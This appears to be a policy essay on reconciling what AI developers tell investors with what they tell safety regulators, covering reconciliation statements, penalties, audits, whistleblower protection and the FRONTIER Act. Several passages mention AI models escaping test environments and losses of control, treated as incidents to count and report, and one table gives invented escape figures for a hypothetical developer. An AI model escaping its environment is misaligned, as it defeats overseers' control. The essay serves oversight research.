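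Tesla asked a Los Angeles court that month to vacate the order, saying it had been "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled a false advertiser, according to Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. The court could still overturn the order, though Tesla has already changed its advertising.

The DMV could test Tesla's advertisements against what the car could currently do, but a court has much less to check a forecast against. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit over the company's statements about self-driving.

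### What the successful comparisons shared

The FDA's researchers, the IRS and the DMV each compared something that meant the same in both accounts. The FDA's researchers looked at a particular criticism of a particular drug, the IRS at a company's profit in a given year, and the DMV at whether a car could drive without human help. By contrast, New York had two different costs with similar names, and the FCC had warnings and reassurances that could not be tested with any single number.

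For AI developers, a common quantity could be the number of times a model escaped its test environment in a quarter, or the share of a fixed set of tasks it finished without help. "Capability" and "safety" are too broad. The count of losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI is a promising example, though whether it can be compared with the company's public assurances depends on what OpenAI counted and what it had promised.

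Someone also needs access to both documents. FDA staff could read the confidential letters, and IRS auditors could read the tax returns. Tesla's letters became public through a records request, but such requests can't be used to obtain AI developers' confidential filings under SB 53.

Access to documents helps most when the person comparing them can demand an explanation. The IRS can ask for the records behind a deduction, and the DMV could threaten to take away a licence that Tesla needed. Lurie's team could only publish its counts, and it took another ten years for the FDA to begin releasing refusal letters for drugs it had not approved. But New York had wide powers to demand documents and still lost its case, because the two quantities it compared measured different things. An AI regulator would do better to settle what it is comparing before it asks for millions of pages.

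## Which disclosure rules would make the comparison usable?

Most proposals for AI disclosure would create new documents without making them comparable with what investors read. The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) announced it on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require safety reports, incident reports and outside audits, but it would not require anyone to check them against a prospectus.

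### A reconciliation statement

A reconciliation statement for AI would work like the Schedule M-3 that companies file with the IRS. Whenever a developer published a prospectus, an annual report or a system card, it would also fill in a short table that always covers the same quantities. A table for an invented developer might look like this.

| Quantity | Told to investors | Told to the safety regulator | Reason for the difference |
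|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 40 hours | 8 hours | Investors' figure counts tasks the model finishes half the time, and the regulator's counts tasks it finishes four times in five (26 hours). Investors' figure also uses better software (6 hours) |
| Share of research automated | 30% of projects | 5% of projects | Investors' figure includes projects that staff supervised |
| Capability thresholds reached | None mentioned | "High" in cybersecurity | Lawyers judged the threshold not material to shareholders |
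| Escapes from test environments, July to September | 2 | 14 | The other 12 affected no outside system |

Task length here means the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks the model can finish. The first line shows how "40 hours" and "8 hours" could both be true, though a reader who saw only those two figures might suspect a lie. The regulator can ask for the test records behind the 26 hours. New York's case against Exxon failed largely because the state compared two different costs, and a table like this would expose that kind of mistake before anyone sued.

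A developer could evade the rule by blaming "methodology" for the whole gap between the figures it gives investors and those it gives the regulator, so the form should require it to state, in numbers, how much of the gap each reason explains and how much remains unexplained. A developer could also stop giving investors figures, so the regulator's column should be compulsory even when the investors' column is blank. The public should see both columns, except for any figure that would help an attacker.

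Some of these quantities cannot yet be measured well enough for such a table. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because the comparable transparency reports and outside audits it calls for depend on methods "that do not yet exist". Escapes would be the best place to start, since a regulator can define and count them without waiting for better tests.

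The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish summaries of their safety reports in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compile what developers tell regulators, but the Act does not require a statement reconciling that with what they tell investors.

The SEC seems unlikely to require the investor disclosures this comparison needs soon. Its Investor Advisory Committee voted in December 2025 to recommend that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). SEC Chairman Paul Atkins replied that investors could rely on existing "principles-based rules", as Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* reports.

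### Filing investor claims with the safety regulator

A simpler rule would require developers to send the safety regulator every specific capability claim they make to investors, including those in private pitch decks. The regulator would then receive the same claims as investors, as in Farrell and Gibbons's public game. A developer that told investors its model could run a research laboratory would have to expect questions about what else the model could do unsupervised.

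American law already has a similar rule for listed companies. Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, generally requires a company that gives important information to selected investors to make it public. The rule now covers Anthropic, but not OpenAI, which raises money privately.

Executives could avoid a filing rule by making their boldest claims aloud, or by letting a fund that resells the shares make them. They could also use phrases that are too vague to check, such as "the AGI era". A regulator could partly address this by requiring a written record of any claim that includes a number, a date or a named capability. Limiting the requirement to those claims would also spare the regulator from reading thousands of slides about market size.

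The FRONTIER Act contains no such duty, and it could make the comparison harder. Its main ban on false statements covers only the safety report that a developer publishes with each model, and only statements the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. California's SB 53 appears to cover misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. But the federal bill would override state rules on transparency about such risks, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 as one of the laws the bill targets. A false reassurance about catastrophic risk in a pitch deck might then break only securities law.

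### Letting the authorities compare notes

The SEC had months to read Anthropic's draft prospectus before the public saw it. SEC staff routinely question companies about their drafts, but they can't ask about accidents they don't know about. If California's emergency office or a federal AI regulator could share confidential incident reports with the SEC, its staff could ask why a prospectus left out an incident. Investors would then get a better prospectus, even though they wouldn't see the reports themselves.

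Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The bill doesn't name the SEC as a recipient.

The federal bill would, however, give the authorities more to share. California counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The bill has no such condition, so reports under it would probably include break-ins like the ones Anthropic disclosed in July.

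If the safety regulator shares incident reports, developers could write them less frankly because shareholders might sue over them, an effect Farrell and Gibbons called subversion. The regulator could partly prevent this by sharing only the fixed quantities, such as the number and type of incidents, and keeping the engineers' explanations to itself.

### When misreporting pays

Comparable documents won't discourage a developer that expects to profit even if someone notices the difference. Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain from a false claim and L the penalty. Misreporting pays when

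(1 − p)G > pL.

The left side is the gain multiplied by the chance of not getting caught, and the right side is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The formula assumes that a developer that gets caught both loses the gain and pays the penalty.

*Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale of shares, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Suppose a hypothetical developer raises $100 billion at a similar valuation, and 5% of its share price is due to a false claim about its models. The developer gains $5 billion from the claim. The smallest penalty that would deter it depends on the chance of detection.

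| Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $45 billion |
| 25% | $15 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion |
| 80% | $1.25 billion |
| 95% | $263 million |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter this developer only if the chance of detection were above 99.98%. The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so a false report that stood for a year could cost $365 million. That would deter the developer if the chance of detection were above about 93%.

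Even these figures overstate how well the safety laws deter developers, because a safety fine doesn't make a developer repay its shareholders. If the developer could keep the $5 billion, no fine below that amount would deter it, even if detection were certain. Safety fines therefore depend on investors' lawsuits to take back the gain.

Legislators are unlikely to approve a $45 billion fine. But if better access to documents raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the necessary penalty would fall by eight-ninths. Rules that help people find false statements therefore deserve priority over larger fines.

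### An officer's signature

The people who decide what a company says gain much less than the company does, so a smaller penalty can deter them. Anthropic's seven co-founders sold 23.6 million shares at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*, for about $1.96 billion. If seven founders of the invented developer sold as much, each would make about $14 million more from the sale because of the false claim. They would also gain on the shares they kept, but the prospect of prison might still deter them.

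Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their annual and quarterly reports. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. Requiring a similar certification of the reconciliation statement would make one person answerable for both accounts. At present a developer's lawyers can finish the prospectus and its safety staff can finish the system card without anyone having to read both.

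An officer could avoid responsibility by staying ignorant, or by having each department certify its own part. The certificate should therefore also state that the officer had staff compare the documents and saw the differences they found. The FRONTIER Act requires a signature from the lead auditor, but not from anyone at the developer.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of any frontier developer that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Auditors would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework and could read the unredacted versions of its published documents.

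Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed organisation. At least every six months, the organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw the report.

Several groups want outside checks of this kind. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". Anthropic's own draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.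 Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let embedded evaluators work inside their offices, though either company could withdraw its promise.

None of this guarantees access to both sets of documents. An auditor under the federal bill could demand whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but a developer could argue that its pitch decks are irrelevant because the audit concerns the safety framework. Congress could prevent this by adding claims to investors to the list of things auditors must check. The bill also lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, which protects secrets but makes it harder to compare two long documents.

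Auditors need a reason to be careful too. An accountant who certifies part of a prospectus can owe money to shareholders if that part is wrong. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. They could lose their licence for poor work, but that is a weaker threat to a firm with few other clients.

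An audit can also change the behaviour it examines. *Auditing, Disclosure, and Verification in Decentralized Decision Problems* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2016) analyses two decision-makers who act one after the other. Only the first knows the facts, and the second can either rely on the first's word or inspect what the first did.

Suppose a developer wants weaker safeguards and lighter rules than the regulator does, and the regulator judges a model's danger by looking at its safeguards. The developer then has a reason to choose even weaker safeguards, so that the model looks harmless. If the disagreement is large enough, both sides do better when the regulator promises not to inspect the safeguards. Auditors of AI developers can avoid this problem by examining the test results directly instead of inferring the danger from the safeguards.

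### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside senior management who knows that a pitch deck and a safety report contradict each other. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation makes such contradictions more likely to be detected, at little public expense. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, included a section on whistleblower protection, and so does Anthropic's bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The official summary of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, lists no such section. California's whistleblower protection might survive the federal bill, because whistleblowing isn't among the subjects on which the bill would override state law.

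Existing law rewards whistleblowers far more for reporting that a company misled investors than for reporting safety problems. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even a reward of 30% of its maximum fine would be only $300,000, which would do little to make up for losing a well-paid career.

A developer could weaken any such law by keeping its fundraising and safety teams apart, so that no employee sees both accounts. A published reconciliation statement would also help with this, because a safety engineer who read it could recognise a false figure without seeing the pitch deck.

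### A second prospectus for the public

A prospectus covers harm to other people only where it could cost shareholders money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposed that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products do to everyone else. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of AI harms with the charity Oxfam, and compared the register's 103 entries with the filing. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. Anthropic would have to say in the statement who checks an AI system's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

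As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has a related duty to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti objects that its reports describe effort rather than results. A rule built on that duty also wouldn't apply to a developer with an ordinary corporate charter.

A developer could also answer that someone else's system caused the harm. Chakravorti's examples include a Polish doctor whose skills declined and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content, and he attributes neither case to Anthropic's models. The statement would be easier to enforce if it covered only harms connected with the developer's own products. It would help readers compare what the developer tells investors with what it tells regulators only if it counted the same incidents as the prospectus.

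### Vaguer documents and fewer tests

All these rules give lawyers a reason to make every account equally vague. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic's prospectus lists the company's openness about danger as itself a risk, because opponents could cite it in court. A plaintiff could use a system card that gives an escape rate of 3.1% as evidence, but would find one that says models "may occasionally behave unexpectedly" much less useful. If the system card and the prospectus both used that vague sentence, a cross-audience check would find no mismatch, even though readers would no longer have the escape rate.

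Developers may respond to legal risk by disclosing only in general terms, but so far this is mostly a fear. Anthropic published detailed test results shortly before and after its public filing, despite the risk. Requiring developers to report fixed quantities would make it harder for them to be vague, and protecting them when they make honest mistakes would make vagueness less tempting. The FRONTIER Act includes the same good-faith exemption as SB 53.

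A developer could also stop publishing results that the law doesn't require, or stop running the tests. The federal bill would make developers publish the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so a developer that committed to fewer tests would have fewer embarrassing results to publish. To address this, the bill would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements would need to include a core set of tests that every developer runs.

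### What rivals learn

Competitors may learn from disclosures how far ahead a developer is, and that can make a race more or less dangerous. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, development teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's capabilities.

Disclosing how far ahead a developer is can make a rival more or less likely to skip its safety tests. Suppose skipping them would save the rival two months. If it learns that it is one month behind, it could take the lead by skipping them, so the disclosure increases the danger. If it learns that it is six months behind, skipping them wouldn't win the race. A rival that had wrongly believed the race was close might decide to run the tests after all.

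The regulator should receive exact figures for task length and research automation, while the public gets broad ranges or figures several months old. Incident counts reveal less about which developer is ahead, so developers could publish them promptly.

### Just enough disclosure

Developers might disclose only enough to prevent a stricter law. Suijs and Wielhouwer modelled two companies that compete for an investor's money under the threat of a disclosure rule. Each company chooses how often its reports will be correct, from 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, to 100%.

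A modest improvement in accuracy can be worthless to the investor. Suppose the investor can either keep their money safe or put it into a project that is equally likely to triple it or lose it all. In the model, a bad report will put the investor off only if reports are correct more than two-thirds of the time. A company whose reports are correct 60% of the time gives the investor some information, but not enough to change the decision.

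When a disclosure rule would be easy to impose, the two companies could prevent it only if one disclosed more than the other, and the one that disclosed less benefited from the other's openness. Something similar could happen if Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises about embedded evaluators persuaded Congress that it didn't need to act, because developers that had promised nothing would escape the law too.

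Suijs and Wielhouwer also found that the threat of a rule can serve investors better than the rule itself, so a bill that never passes may still improve disclosure, though perhaps not enough. They cite American companies' reports on their environmental liabilities, which improved in the early 1990s when the SEC threatened to regulate them but remained inadequate until further rules in 1996.

Compulsory reporting can also achieve little. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) simulated banks that share information about money laundering. An honest warning could bring a bank a costly investigation and show rivals what it was able to detect, so banks had reasons to understate the risk. Compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible result, barely more than the 54% achieved without any sharing. Rewarding banks when their risk estimates matched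 investigators' later findings achieved 87%.

An AI regulator could borrow that idea by asking each developer for the chance that one of its models will escape a test environment in the next quarter, then penalizing the answer by the square of its error. A developer that believes the chance is 30% can expect a penalty of 0.21 points if it says so, and 0.27 if it claims 5%. The method works only for events common enough to check, so it could improve reports of escapes but not estimates of human extinction.
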